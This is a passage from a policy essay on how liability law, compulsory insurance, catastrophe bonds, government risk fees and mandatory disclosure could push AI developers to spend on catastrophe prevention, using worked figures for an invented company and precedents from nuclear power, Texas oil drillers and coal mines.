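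A court order would take effect before any disaster, so it would work even if the owners had little to lose and the managers planned to leave soon. But the groups would find it hard to win one. California law lets private plaintiffs bring such a case only if they have lost money or property through the practice. The judge would also have to decide whether an entire line of research is unlawful when estimates of its dangers differ by a factor of a hundred or more. No court has ruled on either suit.

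### Federal and European law

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, have argued that liability law would work better. In October, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, or face unspecified consequences.

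Legal experts quoted by Eastland doubt that existing law is strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and a customer who gave the model its instructions. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. With the law this unsettled, an analyst can in good faith enter a low probability that the harm will come back to the company. The Florida attorney general's June 2026 suit over harm to ChatGPT users may help to settle some of these questions. It claims negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

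The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. From 9 December 2026 it covers software and AI systems, and people harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. For as long as the maker controls the software, it can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People can also claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. That rule would have helped DuPont's neighbours, whose case depended on the company's internal documents.

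The directive will do less for catastrophic harm. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but it doesn't cover businesses' financial losses. It applies only to products on the market, so it wouldn't cover an experiment like OpenAI's. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, which is a tempting defence after an unprecedented disaster. Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. Januschewsky reported that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

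A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring negligence claims over AI. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about risky systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

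In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. Companies can be fined under the AI Act, but the fines do not compensate victims and may be unrelated in size to their losses. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk says some members of the Parliament believe that people and businesses in Europe are not fully protected when a large company's experiment goes wrong.

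### Who pays, and how much

A legislator who wants to fill these gaps must first decide who pays. Several companies may have contributed to a disaster, including the developer that trained the model, another that modified it, a cloud provider that ran it and a business that used it. Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt the businesses that use them. Developers who had worked on the same model would be jointly and severally liable, meaning that each would owe the victims the entire sum and could then claim a share from the others. This protects the victims if one developer goes bankrupt, and it gives a rich developer a reason to be careful about whose model it builds on.

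The bill would also cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version for five years after release, even though it cannot recall the model or monitor its use, and may earn little from it. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, and this rule would probably do so for the most capable models. Supporters could reply that a model too dangerous for its developer to accept liability for should not be public. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the models are, which the law cannot determine.

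Porcaro would instead let victims collect from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. A bank that gives an AI agent unlimited access to its payment system can prevent some accidents more cheaply than the developer can. If only the developer pays, the bank loses one reason to limit that access, although the developer could require limits in its contract.

The other decision is how much the company pays. Ordinary damages equal the victim's loss. American courts can add punitive damages, partly because many harms never lead to a successful lawsuit. If victims win only 40% of the time, a company that pays 2.5 times the damage when it loses will, on average, pay the full cost of the harm. This works for small harms but not for the invented company, which cannot pay for the $200 billion harm even once, so multiplying the damages by 2.5 would not cost its owners any more.

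### Punitive damages for the risk taken

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would impose the extra damages in smaller cases that the company can afford to pay. If an AI system causes a modest harm, and the same behaviour could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate, the company would pay for the modest harm and also for the risk of the disaster. A simplified version of the charge is:

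punitive damages = q × (H − D)

Here q is the chance that an incident of this kind would have turned into the catastrophe, H is the size of the catastrophic harm, and D is what the company could expect to pay if it happened. In the earlier near-miss example, the invented company has four incidents a year, and one in a thousand turns into the $200 billion harm. D is the $16 billion that its owners already expect to lose. Each incident would therefore cost the company 0.1% × ($200 billion − $16 billion), or $184 million, for a total of $736 million a year.

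If the mitigation halved the number of incidents, it would save the company $368 million a year in punitive damages. With the $32 million that its owners already count, the total is $400 million, the same amount that the mitigation saves everyone combined. Even a manager with a four-year horizon and a 15% hurdle rate would value those savings at about $1.14 billion and easily approve the project. The design works on paper because it replaces one bill that the company could never pay with smaller bills that it can pay each year.

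The charge also depends on q, the probability that an incident would become a catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the court thought that probability was one in 10,000, the charge would fall to about $18 million. At one in 100 it would be $1.84 billion. Each side would hire experts, and a jury would have to choose between them. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a schedule of charges for particular kinds of incident. Whoever wrote the schedule would also have to guess, but the guess may still be better than current law, which in effect sets q at zero.

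The threat of a $184 million charge also gives a company a strong reason to hide small incidents. If hiding one gave it a 50% chance of escaping the charge, hiding it would be worth $92 million. California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents suggests this worry is realistic, even though no such charge exists yet. Weil's rule would need a duty to report incidents, with penalties for hiding them that exceed what the company would gain by doing so.

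A company might also respond in good faith without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train its agents never to fill in government forms, which would prevent only one kind of embarrassing incident. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one, and would set their size by how closely the two risks rise and fall together. This limit is sensible, but courts would have to estimate a second uncertain quantity. The rule also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without smaller incidents first.

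American law would have to change as well. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The $184 million charge would be 184 times the damage from a small incident that did $1 million of harm. Weil considers legislation more likely than a change by judges, and legislation would also let companies know the rule before the first accident. A regulator might avoid the constitutional problem by collecting the charge as a fee, but the charge would then be closer to a tax on risk than to damages in a lawsuit.

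### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes leaving the responsible company's liability unchanged but making the other leading AI developers cover any damages that remain after it runs out of money. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American states already do something similar with insurers. When one fails, an association of the others pays its customers' claims.

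Suppose the invented company had four rivals that could each pay $40 billion. After the disaster, the company would lose its $40 billion and the rivals would share the remaining $160 billion. The mitigation would still save the company's owners only $32 million a year, so its manager would still reject it.

The rivals, however, would now care about the decision, because each would also save $32 million a year if the company bought the mitigation. Valued over four years at 15%, the savings of all five companies add up to about $457 million, which is more than the $400 million cost. The rivals could together pay at least $309 million towards it and leave everyone better off. All four would have to join in, because without one of them the remaining savings would be worth only about $365 million.

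If developers had to pay for each other's disasters, each would benefit when its competitors copied its safety tools. Friedman therefore expects developers to share those tools, agree on safety practices and watch one another. Such agreements could break competition law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption. Large developers might then use their monitoring powers to keep small rivals out of the market, and the exemption would make this harder to challenge.

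Spreading the bill can also create moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own money, so its owners lose as much as they would today. Friedman also considers starting the shared payments earlier, for example to save a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough. That seems unwise, because reckless companies would claim to be close to one, and their owners would have less to lose.

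The formula is a more serious weakness. Computing power and revenue are easy to measure, but they reflect a developer's size and reveal little about how careful it is. A company that tested a model for four more weeks would use no less computing power, so its share of the bill would not fall. The rivals might also be unable to pay, because an AI catastrophe could destroy much of their value too. A developer in a country outside the scheme would contribute nothing, even though its models could be just as dangerous.

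Friedman acknowledges that the plan needs good liability law. If courts rarely hold the first company liable, its rivals would rarely have to pay. Combining the plan with strict liability would help a great deal. At an 80% return probability, the five developers together would value four years of savings at about $914 million, so the mitigation would be worthwhile for the group even if two refused to contribute.

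### The nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes liability rules for AI based on those for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. A statute could define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure or the target, such as a power grid. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. It would also be capped, and Trout suggests there is little point in setting the cap much above $200 billion.

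Trout would make the developer alone liable because research on liability generally finds that developers can prevent accidents most cheaply. Their advantage grows as models act more independently and customers understand less about them. Having a single defendant would also reduce the number of lawsuits, and an insurer would not have to pay several companies for the same disaster. The argument is weaker when a customer ignores warnings or removes safeguards, since the customer could then have prevented the accident more cheaply.

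Trout defends the cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. A legal limit well above the company's means would not reduce its liability in practice, and it would make the risk easier to insure. A $200 billion cap was well above the means of most developers in 2024, but it is no longer above those of the largest. Anthropic's owners now have about $1.5 trillion at stake. If one of its models caused $1 trillion of harm, the cap would protect them from four-fifths of the damages. A cap for such a company would have to be several times higher or rise with the company's value.

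Trout's claim that developers would respond to a higher cap by doing less, not by taking more care, is also doubtful. In the earlier worked example, where each $1 billion spent on care divided the chance of disaster by about 2.7, the best amount to spend on preventing a $10 trillion harm was about $6 billion. A company that could lose only $200 billion would spend about $2.1 billion and leave the chance of disaster fifty times as high. Trout could be right if safety spending soon stops reducing the risk, but nobody has measured whether it does for AI.

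The cap is irrelevant to the hypothetical company because its owners can lose only $40 billion. Trout's design relies on compulsory insurance to cover the rest of the harm, and nuclear operators have to carry insurance for the same reason.

### Lost innovation

The most common objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful inventions. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does, but earns only part of the value it creates, may decide not to release a model that would benefit society. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and $2 billion of expected harm, and the developer would keep $1 billion of the benefits. Society would expect to gain $8 billion from the release, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model.

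Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would owe nothing and release the model. But it would also release a model with $10 billion of benefits and $20 billion of expected harm, because it would still earn its $1 billion. The law scholar Ramakrishnan considers the benefits that developers don't capture in an article comparing negligence with strict liability for advanced models. These benefits are largest for general uses such as medicine and education, and a legislature could leave those uses under ordinary law and apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm.

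That would make the problem much smaller. The hypothetical catastrophe has an expected cost of $800 million a year before mitigation, which is 0.2% of the value of a $400 billion company. A company that could not bear even that expected cost would be imposing a large risk for a small return. But the same charge could bankrupt a start-up worth $1 billion, even if its models were no more dangerous than those of its larger rivals. Strict liability could therefore concentrate the industry in a few large companies. Kahn raises the possibility that developers might also move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for what customers do with its model has a reason to do the work itself and keep the profit.

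### Raising the return probability in the invented company

If strict liability doubles the return probability from 40% to 80%, the yearly saving on the invented company's books also doubles:

0.8 × 0.2% × $40 billion = $64 million a year

This is worth about $183 million over the manager's four years at the 15% hurdle rate, up from $91 million. The mitigation costs $400 million, so the manager still rejects it. The table compares this company with one whose owners have $400 billion at stake.

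| Return probability | Four-year value, $40 billion at stake | Four-year value, $400 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $91 million | $457 million |
| 80% | $183 million | $914 million |
| 100% | $228 million | $1,142 million |

For the larger company, strict liability makes a marginal mitigation easy to approve. The mitigation would pass even if the manager doubted the courts and put the return probability at 40% instead of 80%. Across companies of different sizes, doubling the probability halves the smallest stake at which a manager with a four-year horizon approves the mitigation, from about $175 billion to about $88 billion.

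This reform would not make prevention clearly worthwhile for the company with $40 billion at stake. Even if courts made it pay every time and its manager looked ahead for the full ten years, the savings would be worth about $402 million, almost exactly the cost.

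## Compulsory insurance: turning a rare loss into a yearly bill

Even if courts made the hypothetical company pay every time, its owners could lose at most $40 billion of a $200 billion harm. A government can address the other $160 billion by requiring the company to carry liability insurance, as nearly every US state requires of car owners. The insurer then has to estimate how dangerous the company is and charge for that risk every year. A disaster that might happen once in 250 years becomes a yearly expense that a manager who plans to leave in four years will notice.

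### How a premium can reward care

Suppose the law requires the company to insure against the whole $200 billion, and victims make the company pay 40% of the time, as before. Without the mitigation, the insurer expects to pay out

0.4 × 0.4% × $200 billion = $320 million a year

An insurer would charge at least its expected payout of $320 million a year, plus its costs and a margin for taking the risk. If the company buys the mitigation and the insurer accepts that it works, the expected payout halves to $160 million. Leaving the margin aside, the premium then falls by $160 million a year from the next renewal. Limited liability no longer reduces the company's saving, because the insurer would owe the full damages and collects premiums to cover them in advance.

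The company would not buy this policy unless it had to, because four-fifths of the premium would cover damage that its owners would never have had to pay for.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, since owners with full cover lose nothing when the disaster happens. Their only financial reason to be careful is the premium, so their incentive depends on how closely the premium follows the risk. If the insurer passes on a share s of the fall in its expected payout, the mitigation saves the company s × $160 million a year, compared with $32 million for the owners without insurance. Compulsory full cover therefore strengthens the incentive only if s is above 20%, and weakens it below that.

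Insurers can limit moral hazard by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, inspecting its work, requiring particular safeguards, or refusing a claim if the customer was reckless. But refusing a claim leaves victims unpaid, so a mandate meant to protect strangers has to restrict such refusals. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm overall only where companies already had poor incentives, because an insurer's supervision doesn't help a company that was already careful enough.

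An insurer with several customers also has a reason to pay for safety research, because it gains whenever any of them becomes safer. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia promoted brick buildings for a similar reason, since a house that didn't burn also protected the insured houses next door.

### Oil and gas drillers in Texas

The best evidence on insurance mandates comes from Texas, where thousands of very small companies produce oil and gas. A well abandoned without plugging can leak into groundwater, and Texas often couldn't make the owner pay. According to Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, mostly because the companies had gone bankrupt.

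In 2001, Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas producer to obtain a surety bond or provide an equivalent guarantee. A surety bond is an insurer's promise to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, for environmental costs that a bankrupt company leaves behind. Producers could choose a bond of $2 per foot of well depth or a flat amount of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. An earlier law had let companies with clean records pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee" instead of posting a bond, and most had done so.

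Insurers typically charged between 1% and 2.5% of the bond's value each year, but 10% to 15% or more if a company had weak finances or a poor safety record. A producer with five wells and a $25,000 bond would have paid about $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) separates the effect of the law from other changes by using the state's staggered introduction of it. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The renewal month depended on when the company had first registered, which was unrelated to how safe it was. So for a year, companies with bonds worked alongside similar companies that did not need them yet.

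About 10% of producers would normally have left the industry that year. The requirement raised that share by five to seven percentage points, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left, up from 17% the year before, while the share among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The smallest 80% of companies cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded, and Boomhower found no such drop around licence renewals in other years. Most of the production that small companies gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

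Environmental results also improved. Companies leaving the industry abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, as one would expect if small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy.

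The evidence that companies left is stronger than the evidence on accidents. Boomhower could use the staggered renewal dates to measure departures. For blowouts and violations, Boomhower had to compare statewide figures from before and after the law passed, when other things may have changed too. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%, which is still large. The benefit per well was probably also large. Boomhower estimates that an abandoned well causes about $120,000 in damage, mostly from the risk to groundwater, but warns that this figure rests on strong assumptions.

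The bonds kept moral hazard low. A bond pays only for what the company cannot, and the insurer can then demand repayment from the company, so the owners still risk losing everything they own. An equivalent policy for the invented company would start paying only after the owners had lost their $40 billion.

In Texas, a company with 100 wells and a $250,000 bond has cover of $2,500 a well, but plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A large company can avoid that cost by selling old wells to a financially weaker one that may go bankrupt before plugging them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that American wells earning little revenue were especially likely to pass to companies with less revenue. The wells produced similar amounts after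 the transfer, but the new owners were less likely to plug them. An AI developer could likewise move its riskiest model to a poorer company unless the insurance requirement moved with the model.

Insurers could judge Texas drillers by their track records, since thousands of companies had been drilling for years and the state recorded their violations. An insurer of AI developers would have only a handful of customers and no past catastrophes to use in comparing them.

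### Nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely, because the worst accident is very rare and could cost more than the operator owns. The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957, set up two layers of compensation for victims. Each operator buys private liability insurance, which in 2024 covered about $500 million per site. If the damage is greater, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a fixed sum per reactor. Together the layers came to roughly $16 billion in 2024. The operators' liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The shared layer follows the principle that Friedman proposes for AI, since the owner of a reactor in Georgia could owe money for an accident in Ohio.

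The whole arrangement would pay for 8% of the hypothetical $200 billion harm. The government also priced some of the risk crudely. It used to charge operators for a promise to cover losses above their private insurance, and it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout notes that the only precaution such a fee could have encouraged was building a smaller plant.

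Private insurers estimated the danger of nuclear reactors better than the government did. By the 1970s they put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per year of reactor operation, while the latest government study put it at one in 20,000. In a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an incident every four years and the government's implies one every 200. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) reports that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. They had little data but a lot of money at risk. This is encouraging for AI, although it is a single case and reactor designs change much more slowly than AI models.

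Insurers also supervise the plants. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only private provider of liability cover for harm to the public. Its engineers inspect plants and give their reports to the operators. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and to the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

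Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen more than tenfold. Nobody can say how much of the drop is due to insurers, because the federal regulator also inspected plants and could shut them down. Utilities also had steady customers and no rival about to overtake them with better reactors, so a month's delay cost them far less than it would cost an AI developer.

### Premiums that follow size

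Cybersecurity insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied it and concluded that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Cyber insurers had little history to work from, and attackers kept changing their methods. The insurers relied on long questionnaires that customers filled in once a year. They based premiums largely on a company's size and industry, so a careful company could pay about as much as a careless one.

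Insurers can also cut their own losses without making anyone safer. After some data breaches, they provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, because a written account of what went wrong could help victims prove negligence and so increase the insurer's payout. Competition also discourages insurers from demanding expensive safeguards, since they can lose business to insurers that don't.

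Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts much of this but thinks the lesson is out of date. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and often require controls such as two-factor authentication. AI may be easier to assess than nuclear power was, because an insurer can pay experts to attack a live model and see what it does. Trout adds that even crude premiums can help, because a premium that rises with a developer's size and the use of its models makes rapid expansion more expensive, whether or not it rewards careful work.

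The last point is right about expansion, but it doesn't answer the objection about mitigation. If the invented company paid $320 million a year with or without the safeguard, it would have a reason to operate on a smaller scale but no reason to buy the safeguard. Cyber insurers learned which controls work from a large number of break-ins. Insurers could not learn from any comparable record that four more weeks of testing cut a developer's yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.2%. By testing models directly, they could probably identify a developer with no safeguards, but they are much less likely to be able to tell whether a good developer has halved its remaining risk.

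### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout defends only a narrow insurance mandate, which would apply to a few major developers, cover only catastrophes and require large amounts of coverage. A mandate covering every kind of AI harm would let developers comply by buying ordinary policies for ordinary mistakes, which their customers already press them to avoid. An insurer can manage small, frequent losses by spreading them over many policyholders. With few policyholders and one possible enormous loss, it can protect itself only by studying the danger and supervising the policyholders closely.

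The mandate would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. If the invented company paid its $320 million premium to a captive, the money would stay within the group, and its managers would control the insurer that was meant to check them.

Trout wants the developers to form a mutual instead. Each would pay according to its risk and level of activity, and none could control the board alone. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which Dattani wrote with Trout and Rune Kvist, suggests that a mutual could enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and share the cost of safety research. The article points out that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. American law already exempts insurance from much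 of federal antitrust law, though members couldn't use the mutual to shut out a rival.

If developers didn't form one, Trout would have the government consider requiring the coverage and making commercial insurers provide it through a joint company. Trout expects this arrangement to bring higher premiums and a more hostile relationship, and hopes the threat of it would persuade developers to act first.

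A mutual would have trouble raising enough money. Five developers like the invented company, each paying $320 million a year, would contribute $1.6 billion a year in total, so saving enough for one $200 billion claim would take 125 years. The mutual would therefore have to collect from its members after a disaster, as the nuclear industry does. The four surviving members would owe far more than they could safely pay, just when the disaster might have damaged their own businesses too. Members worth more than $1 trillion each could pay easily, but their owners already have enough at stake to take the whole of a $200 billion harm into account.

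The members would also share an interest in lenient rules. Each wants its rivals to be careful, and that source of discipline worked well in nuclear power. But all of them lose money when standards delay new models, and low standards for everyone would put no member at a disadvantage. The nuclear industry regulated itself alongside a federal agency that could close its plants, and a mutual of AI developers would probably need the backing of a similar agency.

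### What insurers were selling in 2026

In 2026, commercial insurers were generally trying to take on less AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers and staff of AI companies, describes most existing protection as "silent" cover. Under silent cover, a business's policy against computer attacks or professional mistakes doesn't mention AI, but the insurer may still have to pay when an AI agent causes the loss. Because insurers collected no premium for this risk, some have begun adding AI exclusions to their policies.

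Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one flaw could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. A home insurer, by comparison, can rely on its customers' houses not all burning down together. Insurers may also know little about how well their customers manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately, but in another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

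Trout and colleagues, who would mostly benefit if the market grew, think that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Even that would fall well short of the losses from a catastrophe. Trout has elsewhere estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most roughly $20 billion for one developer, a tenth of the hypothetical harm. Insurers have already balked at covering OpenAI and Anthropic against multibillion-dollar lawsuits, and Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay.

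If a government required $200 billion of private cover tomorrow, no developer could comply, so the law would amount to a ban unless it allowed captive insurers or the state supplied the missing cover. A smaller requirement would be workable, but the premium would not reflect most of the harm.

Waiting for the market to develop has risks too. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 2001 and then withdrew from terrorism cover. Building projects stalled, because banks often won't lend without that cover. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way and set off a slump.

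### Catastrophe bonds and the state

By buying catastrophe bonds, investors could take on some of the risk that insurers refuse. A separate fund holds their money in safe assets, and they receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, the fund uses the money to pay claims and investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise they get it back. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

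With a catastrophe bond, the money is already in a fund when the disaster happens, so victims do not have to worry that the insurer will fail. But the whole catastrophe bond market is worth tens of billions of dollars, too little to supply the missing $160 billion. Investors also like hurricane bonds because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI catastrophe might depress their other investments at the same time, so they would demand a higher return for bearing that risk.

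These bonds would encourage care less than an insurance policy would. A $20 billion bond that paid out whenever the invented company was liable would cost investors an expected $32 million a year, or $16 million with the mitigation. But investors usually fix the interest margin when they buy the bond, often for several years, so a developer that became safer in the meantime would pay the same. Investors also rely on firms that model risks instead of inspecting laboratories themselves, and those firms would have as little evidence as an insurer.

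That leaves the state to cover the largest losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three tiers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme events by covering the insurers' losses. The plan assigns each size of loss to a party that can pay for it. Whether it encourages developers to take care depends on what the government charges, since free federal coverage would be a large subsidy for taking catastrophic risks.

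Trout's proposal for a government programme concentrates on the price. Any developer training a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the danger that experts saw in it. The experts, including the developers, would regularly estimate the chances of particular disasters. To reward honest answers, the programme would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

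score = log(share who gave the answer / share whom the group expected to give it)

If 30% of experts gave an answer that the group had expected 15% to give, that answer would score log 2, or about 0.69. The method works because people tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is. Answering sincerely therefore gives a respondent the best chance of choosing an answer that the group has underestimated.

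Developers would still have a reason to understate their own danger, so the programme could leave out each company's answer when setting that company's fee. The method rewards honesty, but honest experts can be badly wrong about an event that has never happened. Trout also suggests making the fee depend on computing power, which would have the same weakness as the nuclear fees and Friedman's formula unless the experts also rated developers individually.

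The programme would spend the fees on safety research that developers chose. When several developers contributed to the same project, the government would raise the project's total funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of their contributions. Four developers giving $1 million each would produce a $16 million project, while one developer giving $4 million would get no top-up. The formula favours research that many companies find useful, which each company has the least reason to pay for alone.

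A government fee has an advantage over insurance because it could cover the entire expected harm, including harm that no court would ever trace to the developer. An insurer charges only for the damages it expects to pay, so it multiplies the harm by the 40% return probability. If the fee perfectly reflected the developer's safety, the invented mitigation would save the company $400 million a year, as it would under Weil's punitive damages. The state could even charge for the risk of human extinction, since it would collect the fee beforehand, as a tax, and never have to pay a claim.

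### The premium in the invented company

The table applies the different kinds of cover to the $400 million mitigation, using the manager's four-year horizon and the 15% hurdle rate. It leaves out the insurer's margin.

| Cover | Yearly saving | Value over four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $32 million | $91 million |
| $20 billion on top of the owners' stake, priced by safety | $48 million | $137 million |
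| The whole $200 billion, priced by safety | $160 million | $457 million |
| The whole $200 billion, priced by size alone | nothing | nothing |

The most cover that commercial insurers could offer adds $16 million a year to the saving, and the manager still rejects the mitigation by a wide margin. Of the $160 million saved under full cover, $112 million comes from the layer of harm above $60 billion, which no private insurer would take on today. The mutual or government that covers that layer and sets its price largely decides whether the mitigation goes ahead.

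Even with full cover, the project passes the manager's test by only $57 million. The premium has to fall by about $140 million a year for the project to pass, so the insurer must pass on at least 88% of the true reduction in its expected payout. If the insurer waited a year to check that the mitigation worked, the manager would get only three years of lower premiums, worth about $318 million, and would turn the project down. Approval would be easier if the insurer charged a margin. At 1.5 times its expected payout, the mitigation would save $240 million a year, and the insurer would need to pass on only about 58% of the reduction. Strict liability would also help, because it would double the insurer's expected payout.

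For the company with $400 billion at stake, insurance can weaken the incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Its owners could already lose the whole $200 billion, and its manager already values the mitigation at $457 million. Full cover would leave that value unchanged if the premium depended on the company's safety, but would cut it to zero if the premium depended on the company's size, and the manager would then reject the project. A $20 billion policy priced by size would cut the value to about $411 million, just enough for the project to pass.

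## Disclosure, audits and binding standards

Insurers, courts, investors and customers have trouble rewarding a careful AI developer because the developer holds most of the evidence about how careful it has been. A government can require companies to publish that evidence or let outsiders inspect it. It can also require safety measures directly, regardless of how the company's analysts value them.

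### How publication changes the appraisal

Published records help victims in court. DuPont's neighbours won only after a lawyer obtained the company's internal emails, and most victims never obtain such records. If the hypothetical company had to publish its safety tests and report serious incidents, and this raised the return probability from 40% to 60%, the mitigation's yearly saving would rise from $32 million to $48 million.

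Publication could also lengthen the manager's horizon, because in Stein's model managers sacrifice only the spending that investors cannot see. If investors could see that the yearly chance of the disaster had halved, the share price would reflect all ten years of savings at once, and even a manager who sold in year four would benefit from them.

But better-informed investors would still count only their own losses. To investors who require 8% a year, ten annual savings of $32 million are worth about $215 million. The mitigation costs $400 million, so the company's market value should fall by about $185 million on the day it announces the purchase. Even at a 60% return probability, it would fall by about $78 million. Even fully informed investors would therefore have a sound financial reason to oppose the purchase. Share prices would reflect the risk of extinction even less. Extinction would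 destroy every investment at once, so learning about the risk gives an investor no reason to prefer another company's shares.

The owners' stake does not limit what customers and staff can do. A bank can refuse to buy from a developer with a poor safety record, and the lost contract costs the owners money whether or not a disaster happens. Engineers can resign. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, because falling behind costs too much. Staff pressure is weak against a problem shared by every company they could move to, and it may weaken further at a company once its most worried employees leave.

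A duty to publish findings can also backfire by giving companies a reason to avoid research, as DuPont's executives did when they put off a study until someone sued. A disclosure law must therefore also require testing.

### Mines and factories

The best evidence on safety disclosure comes from mining. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010. That July, Congress required companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The mine safety agency already published these records online, so the law brought existing information to people who read financial reports.

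In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their SEC financial reports with mines whose owners did not, before and after the requirement took effect. At the covered mines, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the others. Output per worker also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies gave up some production for safety and didn't merely improve their paperwork. Since the safety records were already public, the researchers attribute the effect mainly to greater awareness of them.

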